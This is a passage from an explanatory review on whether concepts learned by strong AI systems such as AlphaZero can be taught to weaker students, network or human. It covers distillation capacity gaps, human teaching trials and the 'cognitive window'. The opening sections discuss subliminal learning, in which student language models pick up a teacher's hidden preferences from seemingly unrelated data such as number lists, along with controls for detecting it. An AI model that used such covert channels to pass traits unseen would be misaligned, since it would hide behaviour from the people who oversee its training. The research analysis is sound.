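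The full policy also has many outputs that could carry a hidden signal, since a chess policy can cover dozens of legal moves. Li and colleagues found that students in a digit-recognition experiment learned much less when they had only one spare output to match than when they had ten.

There are two reasons to doubt that a hidden signal accounts for much of the chess result. First, the lessons showed good moves, so the students could learn from those moves in the ordinary way, unlike students trained on random noise. Second, the calculation assumes a small Δ, and an early checkpoint is far from the finished network. Tang and colleagues found that Pythia students taken 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run acquired almost nothing from late teachers through full probabilities, whereas students from later checkpoints did learn from them. If AlphaZero behaves similarly, its weakest checkpoints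 may be too undeveloped to pick up much of a hidden signal. But no one knows which Pythia checkpoint, if any, corresponds to an AlphaZero checkpoint at 16,000 iterations.

This possibility still affects what passing the filter can show. A candidate concept might be an accident of one training run, with no value to any other player, but it will still pass if a checkpoint from the same run can learn it through shared weights.

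### Which controls help

The control that Schut and colleagues did use, lessons on random positions, deals with part of the problem. Both groups of students came from the same training run and learned from the same teacher, so both should have been pulled along Δ. Comparing their gains removes the part of the pull's effect that they share. But the size of the pull, ‖JΔ‖², depends on the positions, and AlphaZero's probabilities may differ more from the checkpoint's on prototypes than on typical positions. A stronger pull would then improve the concept-taught students' play on all kinds of positions, which is one possible explanation for their larger gains on random positions.

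An unrelated student tests the worry more directly. It should have different starting weights throughout, including the output layer, and preferably a different architecture. If it improves on the held-out cases as much as the checkpoint does, shared weights are not the main cause of the improvement. Tang and colleagues' figures suggest that this control greatly weakens subliminal transfer but does not remove it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports training the program from four random starts, so suitable chess students could have been obtained, but Schut and colleagues took all their network students from the teacher's own run.

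Testing one unrelated student is not enough, because transfer depends heavily on which teacher and student are paired. Tang and colleagues found that the smallest of their Pythia models passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Swapping teacher and student could change the result even between models of the same size and design. Testing several students of different designs would help identify concepts that help only models related to the teacher.

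Having a third party rewrite the lessons is less dependable. Shuffling the numbers or rewording the replies has destroyed the signal in some experiments, but Liu and colleagues cite work in which transfer within one model survived rewriting. Tang and colleagues replaced all the numbers in the lessons with random draws that kept only the biased teacher's number frequencies. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. The chess study had no third-party control, but one could be added by replacing AlphaZero's policy with an independent engine's choice of move. This would remove any signal in the exact probabilities, but not one in the choice of positions.

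A matched control teacher can show whether the trait itself is responsible. In their experiments with full probabilities, Tang and colleagues used a "placebo" teacher, fine-tuned on similar documents that did not mention animals. A placebo for a chess concept is harder to make, because nobody can retrain AlphaZero so that it differs only in that concept. The nearest equivalent may be to remove the concept's direction from AlphaZero's activations, as Blank and colleagues did with the cat-loving teacher. The altered network would then label the same prototypes, and an identical checkpoint would learn from those labels. If the checkpoint improved just as much on the held-out prototypes, the concept's direction would not explain the gain. Schut and colleagues' control students had different positions but the same teacher, so their study did not include this comparison.

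The digit experiment suggests an easier check. Researchers could train a checkpoint on AlphaZero's probabilities for boards with randomly placed pieces, then test it on the concept's held-out prototypes. Those boards would contain little useful information about chess, so a large gain on the prototypes would suggest that the student was learning through shared weights.

Subliminal learning is another reason to test students on concepts other than the intended one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's probability for all 30 changed. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A researcher who measured only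 emerald would count this as a success and miss the larger change.

A student may also learn what a trait is about without learning the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named the cat in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. The result varied by trait, and students of a teacher that hated owls never named the owl. A test with near misses, like Press and Golubev's, would detect a chess student that had learned to retreat its queen but not when to.

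Subliminal learning of this kind cannot explain the grandmasters' improvement in the chess study, because they shared no weights with AlphaZero and saw its moves but not its probabilities.

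## What a limited student can and cannot learn

Private codes and shared weights can let a student pass without learning the concept from its examples. A student may also fail to learn a sound concept because its capacity (what it can represent, remember or compute) is too limited.

### Representation, memory and computation

Suppose a machine has two switches and runs safely only when both are in the same position. The student gives each switch a weight, adds up the weights of the switches that are on, and classifies the machine as safe if the total is above a threshold. The total is zero when both switches are off, so the threshold must be negative for the student to classify that case correctly. Either switch on its own is unsafe, so each weight must be at or below the threshold. The two weights then add up to less than the threshold, and the student wrongly classifies the machine as unsafe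 when both switches are on. It gets at least one of the four cases wrong even after seeing all four, because the rule lies outside its concept class. It could represent the rule if it had a third input that was on only when both switches were on.

A student who understands everything can still fail a test by forgetting. *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker, Chen et al., 2018) uses a model in which the chance of recalling an item is 2^(−t/h), where t is the time since the last lesson and h is the memory's half-life. If a student learns a checklist of five conditions, each of which takes seconds to check, and the half-life is ten days, then ten days after the lesson they have an even chance of recalling each condition. Their chance of recalling all five is 1 in 32 if they forget them independently, though they would pass if they had the checklist printed on a card.

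A rule can be short and easy to remember but still take too much computation to apply. Most people can learn that a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself. To check whether 994,009 is prime by trying divisors, they may have to try all 168 primes below 1,000, because only the last, 997, divides it. At five seconds per division this takes 14 minutes, so they will fail a test that allows one minute per number. The same limit helps explain the "cognitive window" for explanations, the range of rules simple enough for a person to use. A network that picks chess moves without search has a similar limit, since it does the same amount of arithmetic in every position.

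Researchers can often tell these limits apart by retesting the student with a card or more time. If the score recovers, the student was able to represent the concept.

Missing background knowledge can look like a lack of capacity. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models a student as a set of known concepts and rules for which new concepts those make learnable. In one example, a student that can count is ready to learn addition, addition prepares it for arrays of objects, and it needs both to learn multiplication. A student that lacks the prerequisites for a lesson learns nothing from it. With time for only two lessons, the student in the example can't reach multiplication however good the teacher is, but with three it can. The order of the lessons also matters. Another student in the paper can understand addition only after arrays, so a course that began with addition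 would waste that student's first lesson.

### The best lesson for a person with limited recall

For a student with perfect memory, the best way to teach a threshold is to show the closest examples on either side of it, such as marks 599 and 600 on the overheating dial. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) give evidence in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* that this is a poor lesson for people. They asked 600 people to sort horizontal lines into two categories. Longer lines usually belonged to one category and shorter lines to the other. Each person classified 20 training lines with feedback, then 60 test lines without it.

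The researchers modelled a learner that stores the training lines and compares each new line with them. Similarity to a stored line falls off as e^(−cd), where d is the difference in length on a scale from 0 to 1. If S_long and S_short are the total similarities to the stored long and short lines, then

P(answers "long") = (b + S_long)^γ / [(b + S_long)^γ + (b + S_short)^γ]

The parameter b stands for irrelevant material in memory, and γ for how much evidence the learner retrieves before answering. When γ is low, a few stray memories can decide the answer. When it is high, the learner almost always picks the category with the larger total. Patil and colleagues estimated b = 5.066, c = 2.964 and γ = 4.798 from earlier data on people. To model a learner with practically unlimited retrieval, they kept b and c the same and multiplied γ by ten.

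A calculation with these values shows why the two learners need different lessons. Suppose the boundary is at 0.5 and the test line has length 0.7. If ten training lines have length 0.435 and ten have length 0.565, the totals including b are 11.8 for "long" and 9.6 for "short", and the limited learner is right 72 per cent of the time. If their lengths are 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the totals are 12.5 and 7.3, and the limited learner is right 93 per cent of the time. The unlimited learner is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time in both cases, because it needs only a small difference between the totals.

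For the limited learner, the best set of 20 lines turned out to be two tight clumps far from the boundary. For the unlimited learner many sets were equally good, as long as the innermost pair lay symmetrically around the boundary. The model predicted these errors on the test lines:

| Training lines | Limited learner | Unlimited learner |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
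| Spread evenly outwards | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random sample | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Because of the exceptions, no learner could get an error rate below 21.6 per cent. During training, people who saw the far clumps agreed with the best possible rule 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for people who saw random lines. This comparison is partly unfair because lines far from the boundary are easier to classify. Everyone was tested on the same lines, but Patil and colleagues plot those scores without giving the percentages. On the test, people who had studied the far clumps or the evenly spread lines did significantly better than the other two groups, and did not differ significantly from each other. People who had studied the near clumps did worse than those given random lines, which the limited model predicted but the unlimited model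 did not.

At the end, 97 per cent of the participants could say which of the two near-boundary lines was longer when they saw them side by side, so poor eyesight doesn't explain this result. They had trouble using the difference from memory. A researcher who had taught only with lines near the boundary might have concluded that people struggle with a concept as simple as "longer than this". So people may learn better from prototypes than from boundary cases.

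The order and timing of lessons also affect what people learn. When Hunziker and colleagues taught people animal species with flashcards, the average gain in recall was 0.475 with a schedule adapted to each person's forgetting and 0.251 with cards in random order. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) found that people learned difficult visual categories better when a program chose each picture based on their previous answers.

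### When a stronger teacher gives a worse lesson

A student network can also do worse with a better teacher. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier with two convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, using teachers that had four to ten. The larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as teacher size increased.

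The researchers then tried an intermediate teacher. On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the two-layer student scored 70.16 per cent without a teacher and 72.57 per cent when the ten-layer network taught it directly. When the ten-layer network taught a four-layer one, which then taught the student, the student scored 73.51 per cent. The extra gain is less than a percentage point, but the student was the same size throughout, so it could already represent the better solution and had failed to find it when taught directly.

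Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found the same pattern in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, where improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them. A difference in size is only one possible cause of such a gap.

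Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested how the best lesson depends on the student's size. They taught ten language models with solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 in mathematics. In one comparison the solutions were either short or long, and the long ones included the teacher's second thoughts and checks. In another, the teacher had either 72 billion weights or 3 billion. These are the results for the six students from the Qwen family, averaged over five mathematics tests:

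| Student's weights | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The three smallest students scored higher after training on short solutions, while the three largest scored higher after training on long ones. Specialisation also mattered, because a 1.5-billion-weight model that already specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size.

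The student test also requires the student's score before the lessons, which is missing here. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) added this comparison and found that most of the lessons had lowered the students' scores. Much of the table therefore ranks lessons by how much they lowered scores.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also questioned a remedy that Li and colleagues had proposed. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones had raised the 3-billion-weight student's score to 45.9, above its score with either kind alone. But the mixed lessons involved only a tenth as many weight updates. When they equalised the updates for a 7-billion-weight student, lessons from the large teacher alone worked as well as or better than a mixture from large and small teachers.

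They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. When they compared a teacher of 72 billion weights with one of 14 billion, lessons helped consistently on 11 tasks, and on 8 of those the smallest students tended to do better with the weaker teacher. When they compared long and short solutions, lessons helped consistently on 10 tasks, and the smallest students did better with short solutions on only 2. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test cases per task. When they repeated four of the tasks three times each, they found no reliable advantage for weaker teachers.

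The stronger teacher was sometimes much better. On a task of supplying missing closing brackets, a student with 1.5 billion weights averaged 13.0 per cent after lessons from the smaller teacher and 49.7 per cent after lessons from the larger one. One reason is that only correct solutions became lessons, and the larger teacher had solved 90 of the training problems while the smaller one had solved 49. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only problems that both teachers had solved, most of the larger teacher's advantage disappeared. The result from a single pairing of teacher and student is therefore weak evidence of whether the student could learn the concept.

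### Reading a failure

One of the tasks Kajitsuka and colleagues tested was counting the objects in a list. Their four teachers were right on 90 to 98 per cent of the problems. Each teacher taught students of four sizes, and 15 of the 16 students got worse at counting. The accuracy of the student with 7 billion weights fell from 82 to 56 per cent after lessons from the largest teacher. Since counting is a real concept, a student's failure to learn from a teacher doesn't prove that there is no real concept to learn. The researchers leave the cause open, but suggest that such lessons may overwrite skills a student already has or clash with its usual way of writing solutions.

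A student that gets worse when trained on a small dataset may improve with a larger one. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine students on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 long mathematical solutions. A student with 14 billion weights fell from 50 to 45 per cent with 8,000 solutions, but scored 66 per cent with 32,000. A student with 1.5 billion weights needed 32,000 solutions to pass its original score, and one with 0.5 billion still scored 11 per cent after 220,000, down from 14 before training. The researchers enlarged the training batches along with the data, so the number of weight updates stayed roughly constant and cannot explain the recoveries.

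Even the smallest student had not reached its limit. Luo and colleagues took a copy of it that had studied 128,000 long solutions and let it practise on problems with a reward for each correct answer. It ended 13 per cent above the baseline student, which had studied no long solutions. It had learned something useful from them that did not show in its score right after teaching.

Part of the early damage comes from the length of the solutions the student is trained on. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the student never corrects a mistake, a 20-step solution is right 82 per cent of the time and a 120-step solution only 30 per cent. Luo and colleagues tested this explanation with simple arithmetic. After a student with 7 billion weights was trained on 8,000 long solutions, its answers grew from about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30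 per cent.

A student can learn more from solutions of medium length than from the shortest ones, though. In *CoT-Valve* (2025), a student with 1 billion weights learned school mathematics from solutions of different lengths. It scored 43.8 per cent after training on solutions averaging 116 tokens, 57.0 per cent with 280 tokens and 52.5 per cent with 497.

When a student fails to learn a concept, researchers should try different student sizes, forms of lesson and amounts of training before concluding that the concept is at fault. They should also teach the same students a concept that humans already know to be sound but the students lack. If the students can't learn that one either, the teaching is probably at fault. If they learn it easily but make no progress on the new concept under any combination of size, lesson and training, even when the student is almost as capable as the teacher,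 the evidence against the new concept is much stronger.

Schut and colleagues' filter for chess concepts tested each candidate with only one checkpoint and one teaching method, so it may have discarded some good concepts. This matters little if the aim is to find a few worth showing to grandmasters.

### Passing with a cheaper rule

A student can also pass by learning a simpler rule that agrees with the concept on the test cases. For example, the student that cannot represent "both switches are in the same position" can represent "both switches are off", which gives the right answer in three of the four combinations. If only 4 of 100 held-out cases have both switches on, it scores 96 per cent. If the four combinations are equally common, it scores 75 per cent. It scores zero on cases with both switches on. The held-out cases were new to the student, but most of them did not distinguish the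 two rules.

To expose a shortcut, researchers need cases where the shortcut and the concept give different answers. They can think of plausible shortcuts and look for such cases, as Press and Golubev did with their near misses in chess. If they cannot guess the shortcut, they could give the same lessons to a tiny student, which might learn it, and then test the real student on the held-out cases that the tiny one gets wrong. These cases should not need much more computation than the others, or a student that has learned the concept could still fail them.

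Students can learn to imitate the style of a teacher's reasoning while their answers get worse. In the study by Luo and colleagues, fewer than 5 per cent of the Qwen students' answers showed signs of reflection before training, such as a statement that the student would check again. After training on 8,000 long solutions, about 75 per cent did, but the students made more mistakes.

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in students with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. Students of long-winded teachers picked up their hesitations and their habit of thinking aloud. But across all the teachers, including some that gave short answers, students scored lower than they had before training in 41 of 54 student-teacher pairs. The style was tied to a small set of directions in the students' weight changes. Removing those directions largely removed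 the style, but no such edit raised average accuracy above that of the untrained student. These students would have passed a test of how closely their answers resembled the teacher's, but marking their final answers showed that they had not learned to solve the problems.

### Improvement against capacity

A single pass or fail hides most of this, so it would be more informative to plot improvement against capacity. For each capacity k, the improvement is the student's lead over its comparison student on the held-out cases:

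gain(k) = score(k, after concept lessons) − score(k, after other lessons)

In 2019, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared students that had learned from a ten-layer teacher with students of the same size that had learned without one. Students of intermediate size benefited most from having a teacher.

The repeated runs by Kajitsuka and colleagues can serve as rougher curves for ordinary tasks. They have no control students with other lessons, but they do give scores before and after teaching. These are averages over three runs with the 72-billion-weight teacher, in per cent:

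| Task | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 1.0 → 10.7 | 1.0 → 49.7 | 2.0 → 44.7 |
| Working out dates | 36.0 → 57.0 | 53.0 → 86.0 | 67.0 → 87.0 |
| Judging whether arguments are valid | 53.0 → 50.7 | 53.0 → 61.3 | 63.0 → 71.7 |

Testing only the smallest student would have suggested that the lessons on brackets barely worked and those on arguments didn't work at all. On dates, the gain rises from 21 points for the smallest student to 33 for the middle one, then falls to 20 for the largest, partly because the largest already knew more and had less room to improve. It gained 61 per cent of the points it had been missing, compared with 33 per cent for the smallest. The slight fall on brackets between the two larger students is well within the variation between runs.

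Separate curves for ordinary and hard held-out cases would help show whether students have learned a shortcut. If small students gain on the ordinary cases but only larger ones gain on the hard cases, the small students have probably learned a shortcut. If even the largest students gain only on the ordinary cases, the lessons may teach only the shortcut.

A student's capacity also depends on how many notes it may consult and how long it may work on each case, not just on its number of weights. A researcher could vary the notes or the time while keeping the student the same. A concept might need little memory but a lot of computation, and a curve based on size alone would not show this.

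Nobody appears to have measured such a curve for a superhuman concept; people can do all the tasks in the table. AlphaZero's checkpoints are all the same size, so using them as students would not vary what the students can represent. To do that, researchers would have to train chess networks of several sizes and stop each one when it played reasonable chess but still missed the concept's moves.

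## People as the students

Researchers can't make identical copies of a person and give each copy a different lesson, as they can with a network. To measure a lesson's effect on people, they must compare groups, and the result depends on what the comparison group studied. Donald Michie's 1988 criterion for machine teaching is demanding because it requires the machine's pupils to outperform people who studied the same data without its help.

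Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe this criterion as the hardest of three. Weak machine learning only has to predict better as it receives more data. Strong machine learning must also state what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. Ultra-strong machine learning must also teach those rules to people well enough to pass Michie's comparison. A weak system can still perform well, as Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. AlphaZero plays better chess than any person, but it counts as weak because it doesn't express what it has learned in symbols.

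### Explanatory effect

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned Michie's comparison into a subtraction:

explanatory effect = C_ex − C

C_ex is the mean accuracy on new cases among people who studied the machine's explanation, and C is the mean accuracy among people who studied examples without it. The effect is C_ex minus C, so it is positive when the explanation helped and negative when it did harm.

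Explanatory effect measures only what an explanation adds to examples, so it can be small even when a concept is highly teachable. Suppose, with invented figures, that people get 40 per cent of new cases right before any lesson. One group then studies some examples and gets 70 per cent right, while another studies the same examples with an explanation and gets 75 per cent. The second group has improved by 35 points, but the explanatory effect is only 5. If the machine chose the examples well, both groups benefit, and subtracting one score from the other removes that benefit. A low explanatory effect may therefore mean that people learned the concept easily from examples, so it isn't evidence against the concept.

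### The first demonstration

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first trial to meet Michie's criterion. Their teacher was Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, which learns logical rules from examples. The concept was "grandparent", but they disguised the family tree as an imaginary chemistry, with letter codes for people and the label "exothermic" for the relation. Metagol found four rules that together define the concept. In family terms, one rule is that X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z who is the mother of Y.

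The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates with a good grounding in logic. Twenty-two of them, chosen at random, studied the examples, tried to write down the rule and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second, equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task first, then saw the rules and took only the second test.

Thirteen of the 22 students attempted a rule, and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Students who saw the rules without first attempting their own averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

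The fairest estimate of the explanation's effect compares 4.33 with the unaided average of 1.76, because neither group had taken the test before. The difference is 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points. Including the excluded student, who found the rule and got full marks, raises the unaided average to 2.0 and lowers the effect to 33 percentage points.

Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing on those alone would have produced an average score of 2.5. The unaided students scored lower, which suggests that many of them left questions unanswered. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from students who gave up, although even 4.33 is well above what guessing would produce.

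The trial shows that a machine's rules can give people a concept they failed to find in the data. But every student already knew what a grandparent is, and some may have recognised the disguised relation. In a separate experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students to answer questions about small logic programs and name the family relation each one defined. For "ancestor", students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Students who had to think of a name before answering did no better than those who named it afterwards, so the name itself may not have helped. Still, if people understand a new rule partly by matching it to an idea they already have, a superhuman concept will be harder to teach than "grandparent" because they will have no idea to match it to.

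### Correct explanations that did harm

Ai and colleagues moved from classification to games. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses to university students, schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. They suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much, while the children had too much to take in.

The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to claim nine territories spread over three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but people are unlikely to notice.

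A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules rely on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two places in a winning set and the third is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player should first make a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and then apply the two-move rule.

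Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the 58 whose first scores were close to average. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then chose moves in 15 final positions. Half also received explanations in words and pictures during practice. The final positions were rotated or reflected versions of the first 15, so the trial did not test people on wholly new positions.

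On two-move wins, people given explanations did better than people who studied alone (p = 0.028, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 per cent of the time). On one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. On three-move wins, the two groups started with similar scores, but the scores of the people given explanations fell (p = 0.005) and ended up lower than those of the people who studied alone. A second sample, of nine university students, was too small to support any conclusion.

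The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Ai and colleagues tested three kinds of position, which made a significant result by chance more likely. A standard correction for this multiplies each p-value by three. After the correction, the harm is still significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.015), but the benefit isn't (p = 0.084).

### The cognitive window

The harmful explanations were correct, and nobody designed them to mislead. Ai and colleagues argue that these explanations fell outside a cognitive window, the range of rules that people can both learn and use. Baskar and colleagues trace the idea to Michie's "human window" of 1982, which reflected the brain's limits on storage and computation. Ai and colleagues gave the window two bounds that researchers can calculate.

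One bound concerns learning. On this account, a person learns a rule by searching through the rules that they could build from familiar parts. If people can manage at most n clauses, or separate statements, the largest search they can handle is

B = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here p is the number of basic ideas available, m is the number of templates for combining them, and j is the largest number of conditions in one clause. An explanation does harm if the rule it teaches requires a search larger than B.

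The Island Game has two basic ideas (making a move and counting pairs), four templates, and at most two conditions per clause, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. When Ai and colleagues asked people to describe their strategy for three-move wins, the online participants rarely gave more than two clauses and the students rarely more than four. With these as the limits, there are 1,024 possible rules for the online participants and about 1 million for the students. The complete three-move rule has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion possible rules.

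The other bound is on the mental effort of applying a rule, which Ai and colleagues estimate by adding up the symbols a person must handle along the way. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the idea of a board and one for each of its nine places, and finding a legal move on it takes 34. An explanation brings no benefit if applying it takes at least as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. For a one-move win, both procedures amount to trying moves until one wins, but for longer wins, counting pairs saves the player from imagining every reply.

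| Positions | Short enough to learn? | Cheaper than working it out? | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Yes | No | None |
| Win in two moves | Yes | Yes | Helped |
| Win in three moves | No | Yes | Harmed |

The results fit the theory, but three kinds of position are a weak test of a theory with two bounds. Ai and colleagues also estimated the limits of two and four clauses from what participants wrote about three-move wins, then used those limits to explain why the three-move explanations failed. A stronger test would measure the limit on one game and use it to predict which explanations will do harm in another. The result for one-move wins also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that people may need no help to see an immediate win.

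A later trial supports the idea that the size of the search matters. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught merge sort to people with no programming background. Merge sort puts a list in order by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. People who learned to merge before they learned to sort became better at sorting than people who learned to sort first. The researchers' explanation is that people who already know how to merge have fewer possible rules to search when they learn to sort.

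By the formula, teaching the seven-clause rule for the Island Game in two parts could reduce the search from 34 billion rules to about 136 million. This total covers both searches and assumes that students first learn a three-clause part, then use it as a third basic idea when learning the remaining four clauses. It is still more than the limit Ai and colleagues estimated for students, but a teacher could divide the rule further. People who fail to learn a concept in one lesson might therefore learn it in several.

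Researchers can't yet apply these calculations to concepts like those in the AlphaZero study. A direction in a network has no clauses, and the number of clauses in a written description depends on who writes it and which ideas they treat as basic.

### Explanations that AI judges preferred

In these trials, people wrote or adjusted the wording of the lessons based on the machine's rules, which takes expert effort for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried using language models for this work. The lesson taught participants to find a fault with as few tests as possible. They saw diagrams of electrical circuits, each with one faulty gate, and chose the first test to run.

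The best test splits the possible faults most evenly. If any of eight gates could be faulty, a test that divides them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that divides them one and seven provides only 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice as the information it would provide divided by the information the best available test would provide.

A logic-learning program worked out the strategy from examples. Language models then translated its rules into English, and three AI judges rated the results. The researchers checked the top-rated quarter for mistakes and chose which explanations to use. In separate comparisons, the judges had preferred explanations made this way to the human-written ones from the earlier game and sorting trials.

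The human trial had 144 participants after exclusions: 40 studied alone, 62 received the AI-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All practised on circuits with feedback. They then faced 15 problems: five about circuits, five about blocked water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works in all three settings, so the last ten problems tested whether people could apply it to new material.

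Before the trial, the researchers registered a plan to compare the three groups in each setting. They found no significant difference between the groups for circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Neither kind of explanation gave people a detectable advantage over studying alone.

Ai and colleagues then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, those given expert-written explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046), and beat those given AI-written explanations by nearly as much. The AI-written explanations gave this subgroup no advantage over studying alone. The researchers suggest that the expert explanations worked better because they were brief and kept to the central rule, while the AI explanations were longer and more elaborate. The judges had been told to reward depth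 and detail.

The benefit to stronger learners is tentative and would need a new trial to confirm it. It did not appear in the planned analysis, and similar benefits in the other settings appeared only in narrower groups, such as slow readers for lists and quick readers on the harder pipe problems. People also seem to have been given the first problem after their lessons. If so, the researchers sorted them partly by how much they had already learned, which makes the comparison between lessons less reliable.

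The failure of the AI-written explanations isn't evidence against the concept, because halving the possibilities is certainly a good strategy. People may have learned it from the practice problems whether or not they had an explanation. The trial does show that an explanation can get high ratings from AI judges without improving people's performance, so the student test should measure that performance directly.

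### Whether an AI student can stand in for people

Giving an AI model a lesson and then testing the model is a closer substitute for a human trial than asking it to rate the lesson, because a model can rate a lesson without learning anything from it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models this way, using adapted versions of five earlier experiments on people, to see whether the models would rank different kinds of explanation in the same order as people had.

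One of the five was a teaching experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol content. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which show how a case would have to change for the answer to change. Others saw causal explanations, which name a feature that contributed to the answer, and a control group saw neither. On new cases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the control group 59.0 per cent.

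The models might already know the standard formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues invented a task with five unnamed features. They showed each model five labelled examples, with or without explanations, and asked it 300 questions under each condition. For eight of the 14 models, the three conditions ranked in the same order as they had for people. For five more, one neighbouring pair was swapped, and for the remaining model the order was mostly reversed.

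Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, so if the 14 models had ranked them at random, two or three would have matched the human order exactly, and about half would have agreed with it more than they disagreed. Eight matched it exactly, which is clearly better than chance. However, models trained on similar text tend to behave alike, so 14 models provide less evidence than 14 independent experiments would.

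The match may also reflect how much information each condition provided more than how people learn. Every counterfactual explanation in the invented task came with its own label, so models in that condition saw ten labelled cases, while models in the other conditions saw five. A causal explanation added one sentence to each example, and the control added nothing. Any student that benefits from extra information would tend to produce the human order.

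Kenny and colleagues explain when a model's ranking will match the human one even if its scores do not. Let the human averages for two lessons be h₁ and h₂, and let the model's averages differ from them by errors e₁ and e₂. The model is sure to put the lessons in the right order if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

A model that scores 20 points higher than people after every lesson still ranks the lessons correctly, because the error is the same for each. But people scored only 2.2 points higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. If the model overestimated people's scores by 3 points more for causal explanations than for counterfactual ones, it would reverse the order.

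A model that matched people on one task didn't necessarily match them on another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both reproduced the human order in the teaching experiment, but mostly reversed it in an experiment where participants used explanations to improve a classifier. In another task, identifying people's professions from short biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their results only slightly.

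For superhuman concepts, the larger worry is that models and people have different limits. A model can keep the whole lesson in its prompt while it answers, but a person has to remember it. The seven-clause rule that made people play worse in the Island Game might give a model no trouble. Researchers could test this by teaching models with the three kinds of Island Game explanation and seeing whether they also get worse at three-move wins. If the models improve, their success with other long rules would be poor evidence that people could learn those rules.

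Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to supplement human trials, not replace them. In the student test, a model could help researchers discard badly written lessons before they recruit anyone. They would still need to teach the concept to people before claiming that people can learn it.

### What changed in professional Go

None of these human trials taught a superhuman concept. Go offers evidence about what happens when experts study a superhuman system for years. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman programs followed over the next two years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

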